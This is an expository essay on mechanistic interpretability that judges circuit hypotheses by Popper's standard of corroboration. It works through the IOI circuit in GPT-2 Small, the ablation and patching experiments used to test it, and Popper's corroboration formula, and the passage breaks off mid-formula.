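# Corroboration rather than confirmation as the standard for accepting circuit hypotheses in mechanistic interpretability

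## Circuits, features and the experiments that test them

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains a trained neural network's behaviour by finding the internal parts that produce it. Its findings are typically circuit hypotheses, which claim that a named subset of the network's components produces a named behaviour and usually give each component a role. Researchers test these hypotheses mostly by ablation, which means disabling parts of the network and checking whether the behaviour survives or breaks as the hypothesis predicts. The philosopher Karl Popper held that passing a test counts in a hypothesis's favour only if the hypothesis could well have failed, and he called the standing it gains this way corroboration.

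Whether a circuit hypothesis could well have failed its tests depends on what the experiments do. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes what is probably the most closely examined circuit, which has 26 components and handles one small piece of English grammar in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019.

### The network and the task

GPT-2 Small is a transformer, the type of network used in nearly all current language models. It processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely that token is to come next. To compute these scores, the model keeps a vector at each token position, called the residual stream. The vector initially encodes the token and its position, and each layer reads from it and adds its output to it.

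GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of artificial neurons that works on each position separately. Only the attention heads move information from one position to another. A head's query and key matrices determine how much weight it gives to each earlier position, and its value and output matrices determine what it copies from there. The heads of layer $i$ add their outputs to the stream, so that $x_i$ becomes $x_i + \sum_j h_{i,j}(x_i)$ before the MLP adds its own output. Experimenters can therefore remove or swap one head's term and leave the rest of the sum alone. They name heads by layer and number, counting from zero, so head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

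The task is indirect object identification, or IOI. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 Small should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated such prompts from 15 templates and 100 first names, and scored the model by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Across 100,000 prompts the average was 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The model rated the right name as more likely than the wrong one on 99.3% of prompts, although the right name's probability averaged only 49% because many words other than names can follow "to".

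Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend the logit difference over most other scores. It cancels out the effect of any component that raises both names' logits equally, and it grows roughly in proportion to what each component adds to the residual stream. But when the starting point favours the wrong name, an intervention that only damages the model can push all the logits closer together, which looks like an improvement in the test.

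Heads and neurons are units of the architecture, but they need not be units of meaning. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that attention heads do too. Much recent work therefore studies features. A feature is a pattern of activation, often a direction in activation space, that researchers take to represent a property of the input. The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reconstruct the first network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The dictionary is not unique, as Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, so a list of features is already a hypothesis about the network. The parts of a circuit can be features or whole components,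 such as the attention heads that make up the IOI circuit.

### Ablation and patching

To run a circuit on its own, an experimenter has to replace the activations outside it with other values, because later layers still need an input. Kinds of ablation differ in which values they use.

Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero, a value with no special meaning inside the network. Later layers may rely on the component's average output as a constant, so removing that constant can do damage unrelated to the task. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results.

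Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of prompts. Averaging keeps whatever is constant across the set and erases whatever varies, so the choice of reference set determines what the ablation removes. Wang and colleagues used their own templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". Averaging over these prompts preserves the fact that a name belongs in a certain place. It removes the name's identity and the fact that one name occurs twice, which is the information the task depends on. They averaged within each template so that a given position always had the same grammatical role.

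Resample ablation replaces the component's output with its output from a single run on a different prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer this family of methods, partly because the network really produces the inserted values, so they tend to push it less far from its normal operation. The same circuit can score very differently under different ablations.

Resample ablation is one use of a more general procedure, activation patching, in which the experimenter copies an activation from one run into another. It takes three passes through the model, as *PatchLens* (2026), a project to explain these methods to non-experts, lays out:

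1. Run the model on a source prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on a target prompt that differs in some chosen respect, and note the output.
3. Run the target prompt again, but overwrite one activation with the saved one, and measure how far the output moves towards the source's answer.

The experimenter then repeats the last step for every component of interest. Which components this sweep finds depends on how the two prompts differ. Suppose the target is the Mary and John sentence above. If the source changes only the giver ("When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to"), the correct name and its position in the sentence both change, so patching finds components that track either. If the source also swaps the opening names ("When John and Mary..., Mary gave..."), the correct name changes but is still the first in the sentence, so patching finds only components that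 track which name it is. Neither sweep finds components that register only that some name should come next.

Patching can also run in either direction. Noising copies activations from a corrupted run into a clean one and shows which activations the behaviour needs. Denoising copies them from a clean run into a corrupted one and shows which are enough to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two are not symmetric. If a behaviour requires both component A and component B, noising either one breaks it, but denoising only one restores nothing. If either component is enough by itself, denoising either one restores the behaviour but noising only one has no effect, so a researcher who only uses noising would conclude that neither matters.

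An ordinary patch changes everything downstream of it, so it doesn't show whether A acts on C directly or through B. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate these cases. They run the model on an original prompt and an altered one, saving every activation. They then rerun the original prompt with one head, the sender, set to its value from the altered prompt and all other heads frozen at their original values, and record the receiver's resulting input. In a last run on the original prompt, they replace only the receiver's input with the recorded value and let everything after it run normally. Freezing the other heads blocks every route through them, so a drop in the logit difference measures the direct connection from sender to receiver.

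### The search for the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, first making the final residual stream the receiver and trying each head in turn as the sender. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 caused large drops in the logit difference, while patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it. The three helpful heads gave "Mary" an average of 0.59 of their attention, which suggested that they copy whatever name they attend to. To check, the researchers passed names directly through the heads' value and output matrices and looked at the highest-scoring tokens. The input name was among the top five more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. They called the three heads Name Mover Heads.

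They then asked what makes the Name Movers attend to "Mary". Using path patching into the Name Movers' queries, they found four heads in layers 7 and 8. Patching all four together shifted the Name Movers' attention back towards "John", so the researchers called them S-Inhibition Heads, where S stands for subject. Next, they patched into the S-Inhibition Heads' values and found heads that are active at the second "John". Some of these attend to the first "John", and others to the word just after it.

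To check for missing copies, the researchers knocked out all three Name Movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads did the copying instead. The researchers added eight of these heads to the circuit as backups.

| Class | Heads | Stated role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | Mark each token with the one before it |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Detect that a name has occurred before |
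| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Detect the same repetition by way of the Previous Token Heads |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Turn the Name Movers' attention away from the repeated name |
| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy the remaining name to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Write against the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over when the Name Movers are gone |

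The heads are supposed to carry out a three-step algorithm from early layers to late ones: detect the name that occurs twice, inhibit attention to it, and copy the remaining name.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues evaluate the circuit as a whole against three criteria. They write $M$ for the full model and $C$ for the circuit, which they run by mean-ablating every head outside it. $F(C)$ is the resulting average logit difference.

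Faithfulness requires $|F(M) - F(C)|$ to be small. For the 26 heads the gap was 0.46, or 13% of the full model's 3.56, so the circuit recovers 87% of the logit difference. *Case Study*, a web page that grades the IOI evidence criterion by criterion, reports this figure correctly in one place but elsewhere lists it as the drop when the circuit is ablated. Ablating the circuit is a different experiment and can give a different result. If a model had two complete copies of a mechanism, either copy alone would score 100%, and removing either one would lose nothing. The 87% is also a result for the 26 heads together with the MLPs, whose role in the task nobody had explained. The researchers left every MLP in place, and when they knocked out all the MLPs after the first layer, the logit difference fell to −1.1, meaning that the model preferred the wrong name.

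The formula compares two averages, so prompts on which the circuit does better than the model can offset prompts on which it does worse. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, define faithfulness more strictly, as the average of the absolute gap between model and circuit on each example, $\mathbb{E}\,|s(M(x),y) - s(C(x),y)|$, where $s$ is the score on the task. Errors in opposite directions no longer cancel, so the result is never smaller than the gap between the averages.

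The completeness criterion is meant to detect the case of the two copies. It requires the circuit and the model to behave similarly when the same components are removed from both: for every subset $K$ of the circuit, $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ should be small. If $C$ is only one of two copies and $K$ is all of it, the model can still do the task but the circuit can't, so the gap is large. Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could test only a sample. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps, but a greedy search for the worst subsets found gaps of up to 3.09. This is also 87% of the original logit difference, but here a high percentage counts against the circuit. The subsets with large gaps mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not say what the circuit was missing.

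Minimality requires that for each head $v$ in the circuit there is some set $K$ of other heads in the circuit such that $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large. All 26 heads passed, if an effect of 1% of the original logit difference counts as large. With the other three S-Inhibition Heads already removed, removing head 8.10 lowered the score from 1.01 to 0.24. Removing backup head 9.0 or 11.9, after a favourable choice of $K$, lowered it from 0.45 to 0.41. Minimality is much easier to meet than completeness because it requires only one suitable $K$ for each head, and the experimenter may search for it.

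Faithfulness alone is weak evidence for a circuit, as a comparison with a cruder circuit shows. Wang and colleagues assembled a naive version from 13 of the heads, leaving out the backups, the negative heads and the less clear-cut detectors. Its faithfulness score was 0.1, which they describe as comparable to the full circuit's. Random and class-wise knockouts showed that the naive version was less complete, but both circuits did about equally badly under the greedy search.

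### Three grades of claim about the same heads

"Head 9.9 is a Name Mover in the IOI circuit" combines three claims of increasing strength. The first is that the head matters to the behaviour. The second is that its role is to copy names. The third is that the heads, in their roles, together carry out the algorithm of detecting, inhibiting and copying. Hu and colleagues make nearly the same distinctions between causal relevance, causal role and the organisation of roles, and they warn that a single intervention effect can fit several accounts of what a component does.

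Ablation scores are evidence about which heads are relevant. $F(C)$ depends on which heads are in the set, not on how they are described, so the circuit would still recover 87% if the labels "Duplicate Token" and "S-Inhibition" were swapped. Faithfulness, completeness and minimality are all independent of the descriptions in this way, so they can support a claim about a role or an algorithm only by showing that the heads are worth explaining.

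Evidence about a head's role has to come from experiments that test that role, such as the copying test on the Name Movers. For the detecting heads, Wang and colleagues ran the model on random tokens repeated in the same order, text with no grammar or indirect objects. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended to the previous token more than any other heads in the model. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the top five for the induction pattern, and 0.1 and 3.0 were among the top three for attending to duplicates. These are good results, since the labels came from one kind of text and held up on a very different kind. But head 0.10, also labelled a duplicate detector, did not show up on this test. Only four of the eight backup heads closely resemble the Name Movers. The researchers also list checks they skipped for lack of time, including whether the Duplicate Token Heads copy position information.

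Testing the algorithm means checking whether the heads pass each other the information it requires. The S-Inhibition Heads could send the Name Movers either the name to avoid or its position in the sentence. Wang and colleagues built prompts in which each signal was either intact or inverted (the name signal could also be random), and patched the S-Inhibition Heads' outputs from those prompts into normal runs. The logit difference was close to $2.31\,S_{pos} + 0.99\,S_{tok}$, where $S_{pos}$ is the position signal and $S_{tok}$ the name signal. Each is 1 when intact and −1 when inverted, and $S_{tok}$ is 0 for a random name. With both inverted, the logit difference was −3.16, so the model now favored "John" almost as strongly as it had favored "Mary". A table in *Case Study* lists no valid evidence for the algorithmic claim, which seems too harsh given this result. The algorithm predicts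 that inverted signals will make the model favor the wrong name, and simply breaking the heads would not make it do so this strongly. The experiment also refines the algorithm by showing that most of the inhibition concerns position rather than the name.

They also used the algorithm to predict the model's ordinary behaviour. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, then repeating the other name too should make it err more often. Before the clause in which John hands something over, they inserted a short sentence that names Mary again, such as "Mary had a good day", and the model ranked "John" above "Mary" in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of John instead left the rate at 0.4%, so adding a sentence was not enough to cause the increase. Errors rose as predicted, but the model still ranked "Mary" higher about three times in four, even though the algorithm,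 taken literally, has no name left to output once both are repeated. Something beyond the three steps affects the output on such prompts, and Wang and colleagues say that their analysis does not cover it. They also grant that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

### Circuit work in 2026

The IOI circuit is still a standard test case, although the study is four years old and GPT-2 Small was already far smaller than the leading models of 2022. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) studies the same task using sparse features instead of heads. The circuit is also widely known. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which the language model GPT-5 recites the circuit's main classes of heads but credits the work to the wrong organisation.

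Newer circuits are more often built from learned features. Many researchers find these features with transcoders, relatives of the sparse autoencoder that learn to reproduce a component's output from its input. Software such as *CLT-Forge* (2026) now makes it easier to train transcoders and to map how features affect one another. Some researchers doubt that learned features are necessary. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field misread its early evidence that neurons are hopelessly tangled. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a far larger model than GPT-2, and had AI agents write the descriptions. Their case still starts with an ablation, in which switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass raised the model's loss, its error at predicting text, by only 2.9%.

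Full reverse engineering has meanwhile become a less prominent goal. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it was turning to more practical problems. A year later, Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic was making a similar shift, towards monitoring models and tracing the causes of misbehaviour. Lindsey notes that inquiries into real incidents often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Claims about what a model was "thinking" concern the roles its parts play as well as which parts matter.

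## What Popper meant by corroboration

The IOI circuit passed most, but not all, of the tests that Wang and colleagues gave it. How much each success matters depends on what a hypothesis gains by passing a test. Popper's answer was corroboration, a record of having stood up to tests. Passing harder tests improves that record but, in his view, does not make the hypothesis more probable.

Popper first explained what he meant by corroboration in *Logik der Forschung* (1934). The English translation, *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959), has new appendices that add most of the mathematics. *Realism and the Aim of Science* (1983), which he wrote largely in the 1950s, has the plainest derivation of his measure of corroboration.

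### The word and its translation

Popper used the German word *Bewährung* for the way a hypothesis stands up to severe tests. He explains that he wanted a neutral word that left open whether standing up to tests makes a hypothesis more probable. In 1936 Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher of the Vienna Circle, translated it as "confirmation". Popper disliked this because "to confirm" suggests making something firm, or even proving it. Around 1939 he wrote to Carnap to propose "corroboration", which his friend Hugh Parton had suggested. Carnap kept "confirmation", and Popper used it too for years because he thought labels did not matter.

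The label began to matter in 1950, when Carnap published *Logical Foundations of Probability*. He took it for granted that degrees of confirmation obey the rules of probability, and he measured the confirmation of a hypothesis by its probability given the evidence. Popper had argued against this step in 1934, and he protested in a footnote to a 1954 paper. The logician John Kemeny replied that Popper had used the term "confirmation" first but did not seem to realise that others now meant something different by it. Popper's footnote had complained about that difference, so he decided to give up the word and use "corroboration" instead.

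For Carnap, confirmation was a relation between a hypothesis and the evidence, regardless of who gathered the evidence or why. Popper objected to counting agreeing instances as support and to using probability to measure how acceptable a hypothesis is. People sometimes explain the contrast between confirmation and corroboration by saying that a confirmed hypothesis has merely passed tests that its proponents designed for it to pass, but that is a later usage and fits neither man. Popper comes closest to it when he compares a proper test to an unfair examination, which aims to fail the candidate rather than let him show what he knows, though that remark is about the examiner's attitude.

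### Why agreeing instances are cheap

"All swans are white" means that everything is either white or not a swan. White swans, black cormorants and red shoes all agree with this, and only a swan of another colour contradicts it. Anyone who counts every agreeing observation as support must therefore count nearly every observation. Popper says that Carl Hempel, a leading theorist of confirmation, accepted this consequence.

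This kind of support also goes to rival hypotheses. A region without swans is consistent with both "All swans are white" and "No swans are white". A white swan is consistent with both "All swans are white" and "90% of swans are white".

Popper thought white swans and black cormorants could still be evidence that all swans are white. Suppose some birdwatchers have good reason to think that the bird on a certain pond is a black swan, but they go to look and find a white swan or a black cormorant. Either discovery might support the hypothesis, because the visit could easily have refuted it. The same cormorant, seen by chance on another pond, would not support it. The cormorant's logical relation to the hypothesis is the same in both cases, so that relation alone cannot determine what counts as support.

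The number of supporting instances does not determine how well a hypothesis is corroborated. Popper judges the physicist Robert Millikan's value for the charge of the electron to be better corroborated than "All crows are black", although people have seen black crows far more often than they have measured the charge. An exact value can conflict with a measurement in far more ways than a rough generalisation about crows can conflict with a sighting.

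The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* traces Popper's concern with risk to his youth in Vienna, where he compared Einstein's physics with the psychoanalytic theories of Sigmund Freud and Alfred Adler. He thought that no human behaviour could conflict with these psychoanalytic theories. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* retells his example of one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who jumps in to save a child. A psychoanalyst can attribute the drowning to repression and the rescue to sublimation, so neither act counts against the theory.

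Einstein, on the other hand, predicted that starlight passing close to the sun would bend by a definite amount, twice what Newton's theory gave. Arthur Eddington's measurements during the solar eclipse of 1919 could have contradicted this prediction. Popper at first wrote that nobody before Einstein had thought of the effect, but later added a note conceding that Johann von Soldner had calculated in 1801 that light would bend. This barely weakens the example, since Einstein's figure still disagreed with the accepted theory.

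### Background knowledge and the discovery of Neptune

Popper defines exactly when evidence supports a hypothesis, using $h$ for the hypothesis, $e$ for a statement of the evidence, and $b$ for background knowledge. Background knowledge is everything relevant that the investigators accept, perhaps only provisionally, while they test $h$, including the initial conditions of the experiment. It must be consistent with $h$, so the investigators have to leave out any accepted theory that contradicts $h$. Popper writes $p(e,b)$ for the probability of $e$ given $b$, where most authors now write $p(e \mid b)$, and $hb$ for $h$ and $b$ together.

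An obvious requirement is that the hypothesis, with the background knowledge, should predict the evidence:

$$p(e,hb) = 1$$

It is not enough that $e$ follows from $h$ and $b$ together, because anything that $b$ implies also follows from them. Requiring also that $e$ be impossible if $h$ is false would be too strong, because a single observation would then prove $h$ true, and Popper thought that no observation could do that for a scientific theory. This requirement would also exclude some of the best evidence in the history of science. Popper's example is Neptune.

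In the early nineteenth century, astronomers noticed that Uranus was straying from the orbit Newton's theory predicted. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and used Newton's theory to calculate where that planet must be. In 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune in the predicted position. Popper regards this as very strong support for Newton's theory. Yet the same observation also follows from Einstein's theory, which contradicts Newton's, so finding Neptune there did not require Newton's theory to be true. The discovery was impressive because, without the calculation, nobody had reason to expect a planet in that small region of the sky.

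Popper therefore requires only that the evidence be improbable on background knowledge alone:

$$p(e,b) < \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The lower this probability, the more severe the test and the stronger the support. A fortune-teller who tells a young woman that she will soon meet an interesting young man takes almost no risk, so her success doesn't support fortune-telling. One half is only the point below which the evidence is less likely than not. Popper went on to count any excess of $p(e,hb)$ over $p(e,b)$ as some support, but still required an excess of one half for significant support. The philosopher Deborah Mayo later defined severity differently, as the probability that the hypothesis would have failed the test if it were false.

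The astronomer James Challis had seen Neptune before Galle but missed its importance. He had Adams's results and observed the planet close to the calculated place, but took it for a star because it did not seem to move. An unknown star of that brightness was likely to turn up near any given spot, so Challis did not think it worth comparing his observation with later ones of the same region, which would have revealed the motion. He and Galle had looked at the same object, but background knowledge made an unknown star probable there and an unknown planet improbable.

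The value of a result thus depends on exactly what the investigator reports, including in experiments on circuits. A single experiment may establish both that altering the S-Inhibition Heads changes GPT-2's logit difference and that inverting their signals makes the model assign a higher logit to the wrong name than to the right one, but the first is a much safer prediction than the second.

### The measure and its limits

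Popper combined these ideas in a formula for the degree to which $e$ corroborates $h$ in the presence of $b$:

$$C(h,e,b) = \frac{p(e,hb) - p(e,b)}{p(e,hb) - p(eh,b) + p(e,b)}$$

The numerator is the amount by which the hypothesis raises the probability of the evidence. In the denominator, $p(eh,b)$ is the probability, given background knowledge alone, that the evidence and the hypothesis are both true. Popper admits that the denominator as a whole has no intuitive meaning. He chose it because it gives sensible results in the extreme cases.

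Suppose first that the background knowledge already implies the evidence. Then $p(e,b)$ and $p(e,hb)$ are both 1, so the numerator is 0 and $C$ is 0. A test therefore doesn't corroborate a hypothesis if its outcome could have been deduced from background knowledge alone.

If the evidence contradicts the hypothesis, $p(e,hb)$ and $p(eh,b)$ are both 0, so the formula reduces to $-p(e,b)$ divided by $p(e,b)$, and $C = -1$. The denominator is there mainly for this case. Without it, a refutation would score $-p(e,b)$, which is close to 0 when the evidence is a precise and very surprising measurement, so the most striking refutations would barely count against the hypothesis.

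The upper limit takes one more step. When $h$ and $b$ together imply $e$, the evidence is true whenever the hypothesis is, so $p(eh,b)$ equals $p(h,b)$ and the formula becomes

$$C(h,e,b) = \frac{1 - p(e,b)}{1 - p(h,b) + p(e,b)}$$

When $e$ is true whenever $h$ is, $C$ grows as $p(e,b)$ shrinks, but $p(e,b)$ cannot be smaller than $p(h,b)$. $C$ is therefore highest when the two are equal, and its value is then $1 - p(h,b)$. Popper uses the same quantity to measure the content of $h$, meaning how much $h$ asserts beyond the background knowledge $b$. A hypothesis that $b$ already implies has no content, so no evidence can corroborate it.

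Made-up numbers show how much the unexpectedness of a success matters. Let $h$ be a universal law, which Popper thinks has $p(h,b) = 0$. If the chance of finding some unknown star near the calculated place was 0.9, Challis's observation gives $C = 0.1/1.9$, or about 0.05. If the chance of finding a planet there was 0.01, Galle's observation gives $C = 0.99/1.01$, or about 0.98. A success with an even chance of happening anyway gives $C = 1/3$.

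Popper did not expect scientists to calculate such figures and doubted that they would ever have practical significance. He also held that several other formulas would do as well, since they would all rank any two cases in the same order. He wanted the formula chiefly to prove that his requirements for corroboration are mutually consistent and that no probability can meet them all.

### Why corroboration is not a probability

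One throw of a fair die shows how corroboration differs from probability. Suppose we learn that the result is even. This raises the probability that it is a six from 1/6 to 1/3 and lowers the probability that it is not a six from 5/6 to 2/3. The evidence therefore supports the hypothesis of a six and counts against its negation. But the negation is still twice as probable, so if degree of corroboration were probability, the evidence would corroborate the negation more. Popper's formula avoids this by giving the six a degree of corroboration of 3/8 and the negation −3/17.

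Kemeny and another critic, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, replied that Popper was only disputing the use of a word. Popper answered that Carnap's own book defines "$e$ confirms $h$" to mean that $e$ raises the probability of $h$, and so uses one word for two incompatible ideas. The die example shows that the probability of a hypothesis is a different quantity from the support it gets from evidence. This doesn't rule out a probabilistic account of support, because $C$ is itself built out of probabilities, and present-day Bayesians can also measure support by a change in probability.

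Popper's other main argument is that a bolder theory can be better corroborated without being more probable. James Clerk Maxwell's theory of light asserts everything in Augustin-Jean Fresnel's wave theory and adds a theory of electromagnetism, so it can't be more probable than Fresnel's, whatever the evidence. Yet most physicists would call it better corroborated, because it has survived tests, such as Heinrich Hertz's, that have no bearing on Fresnel's theory. A scientist who wanted only high probabilities would say as little as possible beyond the observations already made, and would ideally assert only tautologies.

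The formula matches the physicists' judgment, because its upper limit, $1 - p(h,b)$, is higher for the hypothesis that asserts more. But boldness alone does not raise the score. If the only evidence is an experiment on double refraction that both theories explain equally well, the numerator is the same for both. Maxwell's smaller $p(h,b)$ makes the denominator larger, so his theory scores lower than Fresnel's. Maxwell's theory contains a part that this experiment does not test and that might fail when it is tested.

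A circuit hypothesis that lists attention heads and gives each a role is bolder, in Popper's sense, than one that only lists the heads. If the only evidence is the faithfulness score, which ignores the roles, the bolder hypothesis is also less corroborated. It can become better corroborated than the bare list only by passing tests of the roles.

Popper also argued that a universal law has probability zero on any finite evidence, since it covers infinitely many cases. If confirmation were probability, every law would be confirmed to the same degree, whether or not experiments had refuted it. His own measure avoids this problem because it uses the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis, and he extended the rules of probability so that this has a definite value even when the hypothesis has probability zero. This argument matters less for circuit hypotheses than the examples of the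 die and the two theories of light, because a circuit hypothesis concerns one network and a narrow range of inputs.

### Repeating a test

The first few successes of a hypothesis corroborate it much more than later successes of the same kind. Popper states this as a rule of scientific practice, and his formula helps to explain it. Once investigators accept the results of a test, those results become part of their background knowledge. They then expect the next trial to go the same way, so $p(e,b)$ is close to 1 and another success adds almost no corroboration.

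In one simple case Popper puts numbers on the total. For the hypothesis that a certain result always occurs under given conditions, he finds that $n$ severe tests without a failure give

$$C = \frac{n}{n+2}$$

One success therefore gives 1/3, two give 1/2, and ten give 0.83. The eleventh adds only a little over 0.01. The calculation assumes that every possible number of successes in the series was equally likely before the tests. Popper calls the method very crude for theories that are not statistical.

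The exception to this rule is a success in a new field of application, which can raise corroboration considerably because earlier results give much less reason to expect it. So success on another thousand prompts built from Wang and colleagues' templates would corroborate the IOI circuit less than their single check on random tokens did.

### Why the sincerity of a test resists formalisation

The value of $C$ depends only on the hypothesis $h$, the evidence $e$ and the background knowledge, so it is the same whether an experimenter tried to refute the hypothesis or ran twenty experiments and reported the one that came out well. Popper therefore adds a condition that is not part of the mathematics. $C$ can be read as a degree of corroboration only if $e$ reports the results of sincere efforts to overthrow $h$. He warns that without this condition it is very easy to select statistical evidence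 that favours a hypothesis.

Popper captures part of the idea formally by requiring $p(e,b)$ to be low. The rest does not lend itself to logical analysis because it concerns how hard and how cleverly someone tried, which is not a relation between statements. Popper points out that his opponents, who treat confirmation as a probability, have a similar problem because they must insist that $e$ include all the available evidence, and no formula can guarantee that either.

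John Maynard Keynes, by contrast, thought it makes no difference whether someone proposes a hypothesis before or after examining the instances. Popper retorts that, if so, scientists might as well never generalise from their observations. This doesn't fully answer Keynes, who could value a generalisation for what it implies about cases nobody has examined. Popper's point about selection is harder to dismiss, because it depends on whether the experimenter would have found and reported a failure, not on the order of events.

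Readers can often judge sincerity in this sense from the design of an experiment, without guessing at motives. Wang and colleagues, for instance, used a greedy search to look for the results most damaging to their own hypothesis, and they published what they found.

### When to accept a hypothesis

Popper thought that scientists do not need a numerical degree of corroboration in practice. His rule was to accept a theory tentatively if it has withstood criticism, including the most severe tests scientists can design, and especially if it has done so better than any competing theory.

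For Popper, accepting a theory means selecting it as worthy of further criticism and of the most severe tests anyone can devise, not believing it to be true or probably true. In a 1972 note he adds that corroboration can justify preferring one theory to another, but never believing that the preferred theory is true. He calls acting on such a preference "risky but rational", a claim that Wesley Salmon and Hilary Putnam disputed.

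Unlike a statement's truth, its corroboration can change over time, because it is always relative to the test results that scientists have accepted so far. New results can turn a positive appraisal into a negative one, but Popper does not allow the reverse, because he generally treats a reproducible refutation as final. Corroboration can also fall without a refutation, when a more testable theory appears that yields the old one as an approximation.

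Because the rule is for comparing theories, evidence matters most where their predictions differ. Popper calls the eclipse measurements somewhat doubtful, and they did not match Einstein's prediction perfectly. But they were much closer to it than to Newton's, which was enough to favour Einstein's theory. By the same rule, any reason to prefer the full IOI circuit to its naive version has to come from the knockouts that distinguished the two.

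## What a circuit claim rules out and which rivals it leaves standing

A test can separate two hypotheses only if one rules out a result the other allows. The content of a hypothesis is the set of results it rules out, given background knowledge, and on Popper's account a hypothesis without content cannot be corroborated. Circuit hypotheses differ widely in content, even when they name the same attention heads.

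### What the claims about the IOI circuit forbid

Wang and colleagues' claims about relevance, roles and the algorithm each forbid something different.

| Claim | A result it forbids | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance: the 26 heads are enough for the task | Ablating all other heads removes most of the logit difference | 87% remained |
| Role: the Name Movers copy names | Given a name, their value and output matrices favour unrelated tokens | The name was in the top five more than 95% of the time |
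| Algorithm: the heads detect the repeated name, inhibit attention to it and copy the other | Inverting the S-Inhibition Heads' signals leaves the right name ahead | The logit difference fell to −3.16 |

The relevance claim alone would have survived bad results in the other two rows, and it rules out nothing definite until someone puts a number on "most". *Criterion C1 — Falsifiability*, a page from the Mechanistic Validity project, requires researchers to name a disconfirming result, with a threshold, before they collect data. In its example, the claim that the MLP in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small is a main site for subject-verb agreement fails if, on 200 held-out prompts, the MLP's score does not beat a random direction's by at least 0.10 in two of three runs.

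A claim of sufficiency also loses content as the circuit grows. The claim that some set of at most $k$ heads reproduces the model's logit difference to within $\varepsilon$ is refuted only if every such set misses by more than $\varepsilon$. Raising $k$ adds sets that would also have to miss, so the claim becomes harder to refute. At $k = 144$ the circuit can include every head in GPT-2 Small, which makes the gap zero by definition, so no result could refute the claim. Adding a particular head may still lower the score, as adding a Negative Name Mover can, but a researcher free to choose which heads to add can always reach the target.

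*Criterion C1 — Falsifiability* gives "The circuit is real unless ablation fails" as an example of a claim that is too inclusive, because researchers can always add the ablated component back. Wang and colleagues did something similar when they added eight backup heads to their circuit because the model still performed the task without the original three Name Movers. This added some content to the hypothesis by giving the new heads a role, but the minimality criterion is too easy to meet to limit such additions much.

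### Strong hypotheses and hard-to-vary explanations

Complaints about weak hypotheses predate most circuit research. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) mainly criticised saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly matter to a network's decision, and attempts to explain networks through single neurons. It describes an experiment in which many saliency methods produced nearly the same maps after the experimenters randomised the network's parameters. A convincing map from such a method therefore ruled out very little about what the network had learned.

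To show how a hypothesis gains content, Leavitt and Morcos rewrite one about feature-selective neurons, which respond mainly to one feature such as curves:

- *Very weak:* these neurons are the "foundation" of how networks function. Nobody can say what would count against this.
- *Weak:* if selectivity matters, such neurons should exist. Only their complete absence would count against this.
- *Average:* if selectivity is necessary for the best accuracy, ablating these neurons should lower accuracy.
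- *Strong:* ablating neurons selective for curves should lower accuracy on images with curves, in proportion to the neurons' selectivity. If networks instead rely on features spread over many neurons, ablating directions that combine neurons should do more damage.

The strong version of a hypothesis rules out more results, and it also includes a rival and an experiment for which the two predict different results. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates the hypotheses in current causal and mechanistic work as weakly to moderately falsifiable by this standard. By the same standard, Wang and colleagues' ablation of whole groups of heads tests an average hypothesis. Their experiment on the S-Inhibition Heads is closer to the strong version, because it tested two possible signals, position and name, against each other.

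Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, require every mechanistic explanation to be falsifiable. They also value precision, meaning how narrowly an explanation concentrates its predictions, and a property that they take from the physicist David Deutsch. An explanation is hard to vary if nobody can easily adjust it to absorb contrary data. They define this as being at a local maximum of

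$$hv(E) = \log \mathrm{Acc}(E) - k(E)$$

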